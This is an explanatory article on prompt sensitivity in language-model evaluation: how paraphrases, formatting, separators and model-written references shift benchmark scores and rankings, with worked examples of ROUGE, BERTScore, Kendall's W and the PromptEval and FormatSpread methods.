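# Prompt wording, model outputs and model-written references in evaluation

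## How a prompt becomes a benchmark score

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's outputs, or their scores, change when the prompt changes but its meaning does not. A language model is a program that continues a text. The prompt is the text it continues, usually an instruction and some material to work on. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Each item is given to the model in a prompt whose wording someone had to choose.

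Evaluators can change a prompt in two ways without changing its meaning. A paraphrase rewords the instruction but leaves the correct answer the same. A formatting change keeps the words but alters punctuation, spacing, separators, letter case or layout. Either can change a benchmark score. When evaluators also use a language model to write the "gold" answers they score against, those answers depend on a prompt too, so changes to that prompt can also affect the score.

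### From one article to a ranking

*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 small models on 2,000 news articles. We can follow one of its examples, a BBC report of Manchester City's 3–1 football win over Manchester United, from prompt to benchmark score.

A prompt starts as an instruction template, which *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) defines as a string with placeholders for the input. Xu and colleagues' template for the small models consists of the label "News:", a slot for the article, the instruction "Summarize the news in two sentences." and the cue "Summary:". A script puts the match report into the slot to produce the prompt.

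The model then continues the prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. This benchmark uses greedy decoding, which means the program appends the most probable token and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the prompt is part of that text at every step, changing its wording can shift the probabilities throughout the output. When the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a small shift can change which one the program picks, and the model then predicts every later token from different text.

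Generation stops at a line break or an end marker, and the researchers remove leftover prompt words and unfinished sentences. The remaining text is the output to be evaluated. It is called the candidate, as is the system that produced it.

Evaluators score the candidate against a reference, a text they treat as the correct or model answer. Xu and colleagues had two much larger models write the references. Llama2-70B-Chat's reference begins "Manchester City came from behind to beat Manchester United 3-1" and then covers the scorers and the league table. It runs to four sentences, although the instruction asked for two. A metric then scores how closely the candidate resembles the reference. On a scale of 0 to 100, the summary from Llama3.2-3B-Ins got 70.10, while LiteLlama's output, which lapsed into repeated remarks about the referee, got 40.81.

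The same steps follow for every other article, and the average is the model's benchmark score. In symbols, for a model m:

score(m) = (1/N) × Σᵢ s( m(T(dᵢ)), rᵢ )

Here dᵢ is the i-th article, T is the template, m(T(dᵢ)) is the model's summary, rᵢ is the reference, s is the metric and N is the number of articles. Xu and colleagues also average over their two sets of references. Sorting the models by score gives the ranking, which is what most readers remember.

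### Turning an answer into a number

Free text is hard to score because many different sentences can express the same idea, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences are equivalent are language models, which are also what is being tested. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "Key Problem". Evaluators work around it by restricting the possible answers, measuring how closely an answer resembles a reference, or having a person or another model judge it.

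**Exact matching** counts an answer as correct only if it is the same string as the expected answer. This suits answers like "B" or "42". If the model produces "The answer is B", the evaluator needs a rule, typically a pattern search, to extract the letter. No single pattern works for every model, so a correct answer may be marked wrong because of its format. Biderman and colleagues warn that extraction can favour models whose usual format fits the pattern.

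**Log-likelihood scoring** does without generated text. The evaluator feeds the model a question q and looks up how probable the model makes each answer option a, token by token:

log P(a | q) = Σₖ log P(aₖ | q, a₁ … aₖ₋₁)

The option with the highest total log-likelihood counts as the model's answer, and accuracy is the share of questions where that answer is correct. Every extra token lowers the total, so short options have an advantage. For example, a single-token option with probability 0.3 beats a two-token option whose tokens each have probability 0.5, because the longer option's total probability is 0.25. Dividing each log-likelihood by the option's number of tokens reverses the result. Evaluators therefore often normalise by length, or subtract the log-probability the option would have without the question.

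Evaluators also have to decide how to present the answer options and which text to score. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes three layouts. In the cloze layout, the model gets only the question, and the evaluator scores the full text of each answer. In the multiple-choice layout, the prompt lists the answers with letters, and the evaluator scores the letters. A hybrid layout lists the answers without letters, and the evaluator scores their full text. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), log-likelihood scoring is more common for models that have only been pretrained, which have not learned a question-and-answer format, while exact matching is standard for models with further training.

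Neither method fits a summary, which has no single right wording. The usual choice there is **ROUGE**, a family of metrics that Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004) and that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words:

precision = shared words / words in the candidate

recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

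A repeated word counts only as many times as it occurs in both texts. For example, the invented candidate "City beat United 3-1 at home" shares four of its six words with the ten words quoted above from the match reference, so precision is 4/6, recall is 4/10 and F1 is 0.5. Changing "beat" to "defeated" lowers F1 to 0.375, even though the meaning is the same. Word order doesn't affect the score, so "United beat City 3-1 at home" also gets 0.5. Lin's original definition used only recall. Later work, such as *References Matter* (2025), often reports F1, which keeps a summary from scoring higher just by being longer.

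**BERTScore**, from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, addresses the synonym problem. A language model such as BERT converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence as well as on the word. Tokens with related meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how close the directions are. Each reference token then pairs up with the most similar candidate token, and the other way round. With u₁ … u_K for the reference vectors and v₁ … v_L for the candidate vectors, all scaled to length one:

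recall = (1/K) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)

precision = (1/L) × Σⱼ maxᵢ (uᵢ · vⱼ)

F1 combines precision and recall as before. Zhang and colleagues use the reference "people like foreign cars" as an example. By ROUGE-1, "people like visiting places abroad" shares two words with it and "consumers prefer imported cars" shares only one, so the sentence with the wrong meaning scores higher. BERTScore can give credit for the similarity between "imported" and "foreign". Its raw values tend to fall in a narrow range, so a ten-point gain in BERTScore is not equivalent to a ten-point gain in ROUGE.

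An **LLM judge** is a language model prompted to grade outputs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three arrangements, written here in the notation of *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). In single-answer grading, J(a), the judge scores one answer. In pairwise comparison, J(a, b), it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In reference-guided grading, J(a, r), it also receives a reference. Zheng and colleagues' single-answer prompt lists qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and requests a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. An LLM judge doesn't rely on word overlap with a reference, but it has biases, including self-preference, a tendency to rate its own outputs or those of related models above equally good outputs from other models.

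### Comparing two rankings

Suppose an evaluator runs four systems on the same benchmark with two paraphrases of the instruction and gets these invented scores:

| System | Score, prompt 1 | Rank | Score, prompt 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 1 | 71 | 2 |
| B | 72 | 2 | 73 | 1 |
| C | 68 | 3 | 60 | 4 |
| D | 61 | 4 | 64 | 3 |

A rank correlation condenses the agreement between the two orders into one number, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Kendall's tau works with pairs. Four systems make six pairs, and a pair is concordant if both prompts put the same system ahead. A and B have changed places, and so have C and D. The other four pairs are concordant. With P concordant and Q discordant pairs,

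τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q) = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33

When systems tie, Mizrahi and colleagues use a variant whose denominator is √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)), where T and U are the numbers of ties in the two rankings.

Spearman's rho works with the distance each system has moved. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (4 × 15) = 0.6

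The same pair of rankings gives a tau of 0.33 and a rho of 0.6, so a tau from one study and a rho from another are not comparable. Both measures are also coarse when there are few systems. With four systems and no ties, swapping two neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, with no possible value in between.

### Where wording enters

Prompt wording can affect a benchmark score through the prompt given to the candidate model, because the same model can produce a different output on the same item when the template changes. On a multiple-choice test with a human answer key, the candidate's prompt is the only prompt that can affect the score.

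A model-written reference can also depend on the wording of a prompt. Xu and colleagues gave their reference writers a different template from the one they gave the small models. It opened with an extra line, "You are a helpful summary assistant", and a sentence about what such an assistant does. Changing the reference prompt changes what every system is scored against, but it may not affect all their scores equally. If a new prompt made the references longer, wordy candidates would probably gain on recall and terse ones would lose. Human-written references have no such prompt, but swapping one for another can also change scores and rankings.

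The last place where prompt wording can affect the score is the judge's prompt, a template with slots for the question and the answers. It sets the criteria, the scale and the output format. A benchmark with an LLM judge and model-generated references therefore depends on three prompts, one each for the candidates, the reference model and the judge. Publishing only the candidates' template would leave the other two undisclosed.

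### What "sensitive" can mean

Studies of prompt sensitivity do not all measure the same thing. Some measure whether the output text changes. When Xu and colleagues ran Llama3.2-3B-Ins on the match report with three templates, the opening sentences of the summaries differed only in that one had "equalizer" where the others had "equaliser". A strict string comparison would count the model as sensitive to the prompt, though hardly any reader would care about the difference.

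Others check whether an answer that was right under one wording is wrong under another, or the reverse. (ROUGE and BERTScore don't mark answers right or wrong, so the equivalent is a change in the item's score.) Averages can hide these flips. If a paraphrase changes ten of 100 items from right to wrong and another ten from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the items have flipped. Under log-likelihood scoring, an item can flip without any change of text, because the model generates none.

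Mizrahi and colleagues distinguish absolute performance, a model's score, from relative performance, its rank among other models. If a new template lowers every system's score by five points, the ranking stays the same. If two systems are half a point apart, a shift too small to matter to users can reverse their order. A company deploying one model should worry more about the absolute score, while someone reading a leaderboard should worry more about the order.

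Randomness between runs is a separate source of variation. Greedy decoding gives one fixed output per prompt, at least in principle. With sampling, the program draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. If an evaluator samples once with each of two prompts and the scores differ by three points, the difference may be entirely due to chance. To isolate the effect of wording, the evaluator can decode greedily, or run each prompt several times and check whether scores differ more between prompts than between runs of the same prompt.

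Biderman and colleagues distinguish another source of variation, the choice of test questions. Their evaluation software estimates this variation by default, using repeated resampling of the questions. Greedy decoding does not remove it. On a test of 100 questions, a one-point gap between two prompts is a difference of one correct answer, and another 100 questions of the same kind might well reverse it.

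## Twenty models tested on thousands of rephrased instructions

Two paraphrases can show that a score changes with wording, but measuring how much it usually changes, and for which models, takes many paraphrases and many models. Mizrahi and colleagues ran an influential experiment of this kind on 20 models, and later studies have borrowed its metrics, its paraphrasing method and sometimes its data. The models are now old. Sixteen are open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), such as Flan-T5, Alpaca and Falcon. The other four are from OpenAI, and the newest of them is GPT-3.5-Turbo. The effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to the systems people use in 2026, but the design and metrics remain more relevant.

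### Five thousand paraphrases

Mizrahi and colleagues took the 39 tasks from three benchmarks. Ten were the tasks on which models had scored lowest in LMentry, a set of elementary language exercises such as writing a word that doesn't contain a given letter. Another 15 came from BIG-bench Hard, a set of tasks on which models had done worse than the average person, and 14 came from BIG-bench Lite, a more general collection.

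GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the original instructions for LMentry and BIG-bench Hard. Sometimes it rephrased the instruction directly. Other times it described the task and then wrote new instructions from that description, either in one call or over several calls that also used example inputs and outputs. A member of the group read all 5,044 paraphrases and judged 4,395 correct (90% for LMentry and 84% for BIG-bench Hard). A second annotator checked a sample of 375 and agreed with the first on more than 90% of them.

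For BIG-bench Lite, the researchers used 7 to 12 instructions per task that other people had written after the models were trained, so no model could have learned those exact wordings.

The researchers ran each template on 100 randomly chosen items. On LMentry, they tested 16 models with about 240 paraphrases for each of ten tasks, which gives about 3.84 million answers. The models did so poorly on BIG-bench Hard that the researchers kept only the 11 largest and added an example of the answer format to every prompt. With about 175 paraphrases for each of 15 tasks, this benchmark adds about 2.89 million answers. The total is slightly more than the 6.5 million the paper reports.

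LMentry has its own scoring script, while the BIG-bench tasks used exact matching. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that such strict answer matching inflates the spread in scores between prompts.

### Agreement among hundreds of rankings

Tau and rho compare two rankings. For hundreds at once, Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's W, which treats each template as a judge that ranks the models. Suppose m templates rank n models. Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i receives, and R̄ is the average of those sums:

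W = 12 × Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

If all templates rank the models in the same order, the best model always ranks first and the worst always ranks last, so the rank sums are as far apart as possible and W is 1. If the orders are unrelated, every model gets a mix of high and low ranks, the sums are nearly equal, and W is close to 0.

The four invented systems from the earlier example rank 1, 2, 3, 4 under one prompt and 2, 1, 4, 3 under the other, so their rank sums are 3, 3, 7 and 7. The average is 5, so W = 12 × 16 / (4 × 60) = 0.8. The same rankings gave a tau of 0.33 and a rho of 0.6. W looks higher because it cannot be negative, and with two templates a W of 0.5 means no correlation. For m templates without ties, the average rho over all pairs is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is almost the same as W when m is in the hundreds.

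| Benchmark | Tasks | Templates per task | Lowest W | Highest W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMentry | 10 | about 240 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | about 175 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | 7–12 | 0.32 | 0.91 |

On LMentry, then, the model rankings from two randomly chosen paraphrases would have an average rho of only about 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the task. On BIG-bench Hard, the rankings would agree fairly well. But W doesn't account for the gaps between scores, so some of the disagreement is probably about the order of models with nearly equal scores.

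A Friedman test on the same scores ranks the templates within each model and tests whether some templates rank higher across the models more consistently than chance would allow. The differences between templates were significant on 21 of the 25 tasks with generated paraphrases. One of the four exceptions is BIG-bench Hard's recommendations task, which also has the lowest W in that benchmark. On that task, no template was reliably better for the models as a group, but the models' ranking still changed between templates, as it would if different templates suited different models.

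The most quoted result is that on 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates had a negative tau, meaning that more pairs of models changed places than kept their order. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp came first of 11 under one wording and ninth under another. These are the worst cases from a very large number of pairs (240 templates form 28,680), so finding at least one negative tau is much weaker evidence of instability than a low W.

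### One word changed

Some of the largest shifts came from tiny edits. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 percentage points on average and raised the score of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model from the same family, by 46. In one pair of templates, Flan-T5-large scored 0.54 and Flan-T5-XL scored 0.19 when the instruction was to write a word that "excludes" a given letter. With "lacks", they scored 0.12 and 0.81. The smaller model therefore looks clearly better at the task with the first template and clearly worse with the second.

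This is an extreme case. The letter task has the lowest W of all 39, and for 12 of the 16 open models the same edit changed average accuracy by less than ten points. The task is also small. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) reused the data in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* and put the smallest LMentry task at 26 items. The scores above are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the letter task is the smallest, with one item for each letter of the alphabet. If so, each item is worth almost four points. A shift of five points on this task therefore means very little, though Flan-T5-XL's jump from 5 correct answers to 21 is far too big to dismiss.

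The OpenAI models reacted to small edits too. When "Create a word that excludes the letter" became "Create a term that excludes the letter", text-davinci-003 fell from 0.96 to 0.58 and GPT-3.5-Turbo from 0.81 to 0.42. (A term can be longer than one word, so this edit may have changed the task slightly.)

### The benchmark's own wording

The four OpenAI models scored higher with the original instruction than with the average paraphrase in 29 of the 40 combinations of model and LMentry task (72.5%). If the original were a neutral choice of wording, we might expect about half. The oldest model, davinci, scored an average of 21 points higher with the original wording. Judging these models by the published instructions would usually have led to overestimates of how well they handled the same request in other words.

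The original wording may have done better because the models had been trained on the benchmark's instructions. Mizrahi and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues, who found that models do better on instructions they were trained on. But this cannot explain the largest gap, which was davinci's, because davinci is the original GPT-3 from 2020 and LMentry appeared in 2022.

LMentry's designers may instead have tried several wordings and kept those that worked. Or people may write clearer instructions than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, given that one in ten of its LMentry paraphrases was wrong. Clearer wording could matter most for davinci, which was not trained to follow instructions.

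A few disastrous paraphrases could also produce the observed figure for purely statistical reasons, without anything special about the originals. If nine out of ten wordings gave a model 80% accuracy and one in ten gave it 20%, the average would be 74%, and nine out of ten wordings would beat it. LMentry averages over three original templates per task, but in this invented example even the average of three random wordings would beat the overall average 73% of the time.

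The evidence from the 16 open models is weaker. Mizrahi and colleagues list the difference between each model's score under the original instructions and its average over the paraphrases. The original score was higher in 89 of 160 cases (56%). With the original instructions, Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its average on seven of the ten tasks, while MPT-7B scored below its average on nine. The choice of tasks should, if anything, have biased the comparison against the original wording, since these were the ten with the lowest published scores. So the evidence that benchmark wording inflates models' scores is strong for some models but weak for the open models as a group.

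### Four ways to summarise many prompts

Once a model has a score for each of many templates, someone has to decide what to report. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that this should depend on what the evaluation is for. With εᵢ for the model's score under template i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and k for the number of templates, they define:

maximum performance: MaxP = maxᵢ εᵢ

average performance: AvgP = (1/k) × Σᵢ εᵢ

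saturation: Sat = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP)

combined performance score: CPS = Sat × MaxP

The maximum suits a company that builds a model into one product. Its engineers can find a good template and use only that one, so poor results on other templates don't matter. They should confirm the choice on held-out items, because the best of many scores is partly luck. The average suits a developer who is announcing a new model and doesn't know how people will phrase their requests. Saturation measures how little performance the model loses when the template is not the best one. The combined score suits someone choosing a model for a chatbot or a platform with many different tasks, where the model has to perform well with its best template and also work with ordinary prompts.

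A model's best and average scores can differ widely. On LMentry's rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 0.74 with its best template, tying with Vicuna-13B for first place, but averaged only 0.17. Its saturation is 1 − (0.74 − 0.17) = 0.43, and its combined score is 0.43 × 0.74, or about 0.32. The product team in the example above could be quite happy with Falcon, but a user who typed in a rhyming request without testing it would probably be disappointed.

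A model can get a higher combined score than another with the same average, even if its best result is worse. Suppose another model also averaged 0.17 but reached only 0.60 with its best template. Its saturation would be 0.57 and its combined score 0.34, higher than Falcon's. With AvgP held fixed, raising MaxP above (1 + AvgP)/2 lowers the combined score. Publishing the maximum and the average separately is safer, since readers can calculate the saturation and combined scores from them.

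The choice of metric changed the results. On most tasks, the top three models under the original instructions were not the top three by maximum or average performance across paraphrases. LLaMA-based models matched T5-based models in maximum performance but tended to have lower averages, because they failed almost completely on many paraphrases. Checking the paraphrases by hand and removing incorrect ones hardly changed the rankings. After one task was excluded for an apparent error in its scoring script, the average taus between rankings before and after removal were between 0.95 and 0.99. Evaluators can therefore probably skip the manual check, which was the most laborious step.

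### Estimating the spread from a few answers

Testing many templates still takes a lot of computing. Running 100 templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, would require 1.4 million answers per model. PromptEval, the method that Polo and colleagues introduced, needs only a small fraction of them.

A model's results can be laid out in a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. Each cell is 1 if the model answers that question correctly with that template and 0 otherwise. A template's score is the average of its row. PromptEval runs the model to fill in only a few cells and estimates the rest statistically.

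The simplest version uses the Rasch model from educational testing, in which a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the template takes the place of the pupil:

P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

Yᵢⱼ is the cell for template i and question j, θᵢ is how well the template works for the model being tested, and βⱼ is the difficulty of the question. For example, with a template at θ = 1, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance with β = 2.

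The evaluator first spreads the budget evenly over the grid, so that every template gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of templates. A logistic regression then finds the values of θ and β that make the observed answers most probable. For J questions, the estimated score of a template is

Ŝᵢ = (1/J) × (correct answers observed + sum of P over the questions not run)

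Sorting these estimates gives the whole distribution of scores, including the median and low percentiles such as the 5th, which Polo and colleagues suggest as a measure of what an inexperienced user would get. The method works better than averaging each template's few observed answers because it corrects for luck in which questions a template got. If they were difficult, the answers under other templates show it. More elaborate versions also use a numerical representation of each template's text, so that the estimate for one template can draw on answers under similar ones.

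Polo and colleagues tested this on data for which they already had the full grid, including Mizrahi and colleagues' results. For most versions, 200 answers, roughly 1% of the grid for a task, were enough to estimate the median accurately, but estimating the extremes took more. They concluded that a good estimate takes the equivalent of two to four ordinary single-prompt evaluations.

The Rasch model assumes that a better template raises the chance of a correct answer on every question, but a real template might help with some questions and hurt with others. Because the tests compared estimates with complete results, the reported errors already include any error this assumption causes on those benchmarks. A harder problem is that the distribution describes only the templates in the pool. Adding many clumsy prompts lowers the average and the 5th percentile, and PromptEval provides no way to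 check whether those prompts belonged there.

The same paper also reports results that qualify the LMentry findings. Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on all of MMLU with 100 templates, which differed mainly in formatting. Within a subject, the gap between a model's best and worst template was typically around 10 points. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the gaps were relatively small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. If a template lowers the score in one subject and raises it in another, much of its effect cancels out in the average. Mizrahi and colleagues' W values describe individual tasks with at most 100 items per template, so they probably overstate how unstable the top of a large, averaged leaderboard would be.

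PromptEval also works for a judge's prompt. When GPT-4o-mini judged four similar models using 100 wordings of its instructions, their ranking changed in 36% of cases.

### A public collection of 250 million answers

Another way to reduce the cost is to run a very large grid once and publish the results. Habba, Arviv and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions in *DOVE*, a 2025 dataset. They took 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and varied the prompt in five ways: 13 phrasings of the instruction, 6 styles of numbering the options, 7 separators between them, 6 orders of the options, and either zero or five worked examples. These combine into 6,552 prompts per question. Five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters produced more than 250 million answers in about 5,000 hours of GPU time, which would cost over $25,000 on a commercial cloud.

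OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. Wording is unlikely to explain the whole range, because the prompts also varied the order of the answer options. One order always puts the correct answer first, so a model that strongly tended to choose the first option would score close to 100% with that order and close to 0% if the correct answer were always elsewhere. Averaging the results for each phrasing over all the other prompt choices gives a better measure of the effect of wording. By that measure, Mistral-7B's best and worst phrasings differed by 8 points.

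With the original published prompts, DOVE found that Mistral scored more than one standard deviation above its average in 35 of 57 MMLU subjects. About nine would be expected if scores followed a bell curve and each subject were an independent random draw. The subjects are not independent, since a prompt style that suits Mistral in one is likely to suit it in others, but the published wording clearly favoured at least this model.

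Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the spread, but accuracy still varied by more than 20 points with five examples on the datasets Habba and colleagues plotted. Models got some questions wrong under every prompt and others right under every prompt, so a single prompt would have been enough for those questions.

DOVE covers only multiple-choice tests. *PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that generates prompt variants for other tasks, including translation, summarisation and code. The tool splits a prompt into the instruction, the format, the worked examples and the item itself, and can vary each separately. Two annotators checked 100 of its paraphrases and found that 96% kept the original meaning. In a trial on nine tasks, GPT-4o-mini scored from 20% to 50% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, depending on the prompt. The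 trial used only 50 items per dataset, so those scores represent 10 to 25 correct answers.

### What benchmarks report in 2025 and 2026

Most evaluators still seem to use a single prompt, even though metrics, an efficient estimator and a tool for writing variants are all available. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025), which offers a method for estimating how many prompt variants an evaluation needs, says that standard benchmarks typically report results for one prompt. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, found the same in MTEB, a leading benchmark for models that turn texts into vectors. It uses one prompt per task, supplied by the benchmark or by the model's developer. When they tried about 40 prompts per task on six models, most models' published scores were above the median, which may partly reflect developers picking the prompt that did best.

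Several reviews give counts, though none covers benchmarks as a whole:

- Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues (2025), in *MEQA*, graded nine cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which scored poorly on prompt robustness. Their top marks require at least 50 varied prompts per task and all four of Mizrahi and colleagues' metrics. The benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024, however, so many of their designers had little chance to adopt those metrics.
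- *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) reviewed 672 programming benchmarks. Among a representative subset, 76.7% did not check whether their prompt was well designed. Only about a third of benchmarks repeated their experiments, and repetition with the same prompt would in any case measure randomness, not the effect of wording.
- Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, examined 286 research papers from leading conferences since 2022. About 44% compared different prompts and gave the results, but only 23% named prompting as a threat to the validity of their findings. Most of these papers propose tools, and someone building a tool has an obvious reason to try several prompts.

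Some newer benchmarks use several prompts. Evalita-LLM, an Italian benchmark by Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025), has six prompt templates for each multiple-choice task and four for each task where the model writes text. It reports the maximum, average and combined scores. During development, its designers discarded prompts that none of their test models handled well, so its averages cover reasonably good prompts and are not comparable with averages over unfiltered paraphrases.

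*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which covers literary and linguistic analysis, tested 17 models on 222 questions, each worded in up to ten ways. Human graders marked only the answers to the original wording. Two language models graded the 36,227 answers to the reworded questions, so the measured effect of rewording also depends on how those two models were prompted.

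## Punctuation and separators, and why the model reacts to them

A paraphrase can slightly change the task, as replacing "word" with "term" may have done in LMentry. Formatting changes are a cleaner test, because swapping a colon for a dash adds nothing to the instruction. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) is a widely cited early study of these changes. It tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, which are all long out of date. Its figures are now mostly of historical interest, but its method for exploring formats works with any model.

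### Sampling the space of formats

Their tool, FormatSpread, assembles formats from fields. A field has a label, a separator and a slot for text, as in "Passage: {text}", and a format joins several fields with a line break or some other spacing. The user lists the separators, spacings, letter cases and numbering styles to try. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same labels. FormatSpread can therefore turn "Passage: {text} || Answer: {text}" into "PASSAGE - {text} || ANSWER - {text}", but it never replaces "Passage" with "Article". Extra rules exclude layouts that hardly anyone would write, such as a line break after each label but none between fields.

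The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. Measuring it exactly would require running every format on every test item, so FormatSpread estimates it with Thompson sampling. For each format, it stores a probability distribution over possible accuracies, which narrows as results come in. In each round of the first half of the search, it draws a random value from every distribution and runs the format with the highest draw on another batch of items. Formats that do badly in their first few batches are therefore rarely run again in that half. The second half runs the format with the lowest draw instead, to find the worst format. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers, this method came within one point of the true spread, while splitting the answers evenly among the formats was off by four. Unlike PromptEval, FormatSpread estimates only the two ends of the distribution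 of scores.

Sclar and colleagues used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in each prompt. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. Later papers usually quote 76 points, which is the maximum for LLaMA-2-13B. Adding formats to a sample can widen the spread but never narrow it, so spreads from samples of different sizes are not comparable. With 320 formats, the median was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5.

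A single edit sometimes changed accuracy dramatically. On a task of sorting passages into four kinds of stereotype, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would get 25%, so the version with colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong labels. Most edits had far smaller effects, and under log-likelihood scoring, 11% changed accuracy by at least five points.

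Sclar and colleagues found no steady trend that prompt writers could follow to a better format. They took chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did in about a third of chains, as would be expected if the three accuracies were in random order. A good format for one model was also not necessarily good for another. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, the other model led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time.

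### One character between the examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed even less of the prompt, varying only the character between one worked example and the next. They tried 30 separators, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break, on four open instruction-tuned models. The table gives the difference in percentage points between the best and worst separators.

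| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 6 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29 | 10 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16 | 3 | 40 |

All three benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, but the separator mattered far less on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, than on MMLU. GPT-4o had an even larger spread on MMLU, from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an at sign. The question mark and the colon account for most of that range. With the other 28 separators, the model scored between 61% and 79%.

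Su and colleagues write that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead. Their MMLU results support this for the three smaller models, but only if each model can use a different separator. When all the models use the same one, Llama-3.1-70B always comes first. Among the smaller models, either Gemma or Qwen then leads, depending on the separator, but Llama-3.1-8B never does.

One remedy they tested was an extra line at the top of the prompt that names the separator. It raised Qwen's average on MMLU by 14 points and Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA by 28, but it did not reliably make the models less sensitive to the choice of separator. Llama-3.1-8B's spread on CommonsenseQA grew from 29 to 46 points, because scores rose much more with some separators than with others.

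### Familiar text and internal vectors

Training is probably part of the cause. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of Internet text, and McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that this makes their accuracy depend on how probable a text is, even on tasks where that should be irrelevant. For example, GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of sentences in a simple letter-shifting cipher when they were likely sequences of words, and 11% when they were unlikely ones. By the same logic, a familiar layout should work better than an odd one. The line break fits this idea, since it was among the best separators for the open models and by far the most frequent of five separators that Su and colleagues counted in a public training dataset. But the exclamation mark, an odd way to separate exam questions, beat the line break by 13 points for Qwen on MMLU.

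A separator can also make it harder for the model to use the right part of the prompt. Su and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of keys and values and asked for the value of one key. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator. They removed parts of the prompt to estimate how strongly each key influenced the output. The correct key's influence was 25% higher when the entries were separated by line breaks instead of spaces.

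A prompt's format can also be identified from the model's internal vectors. A language model represents each token of a prompt as a vector, which its layers update in turn. It predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position. Sclar and colleagues recorded this vector in LLaMA-2-7B for prompts in ten formats and compressed it from 4,096 numbers to 100. A separate classifier identified the format from the compressed vector with at least 98% accuracy on each of the 31 tasks they analysed.

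### A bound on the change in probability

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analysed how such internal differences could affect the output. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors for two prompts with the same meaning, at the same layer, and let y be a possible next token, usually the letter of the correct answer. The log probability of y is then a function of the vector, and a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the difference between the prompts:

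log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log P(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient, ∇log P, gives how steeply the log probability rises or falls along each coordinate of the vector. The approximation uses this local slope to estimate how the log probability changes when the vector changes, so it works well for small changes but is unreliable for large ones.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. To first order, therefore,

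|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log P(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

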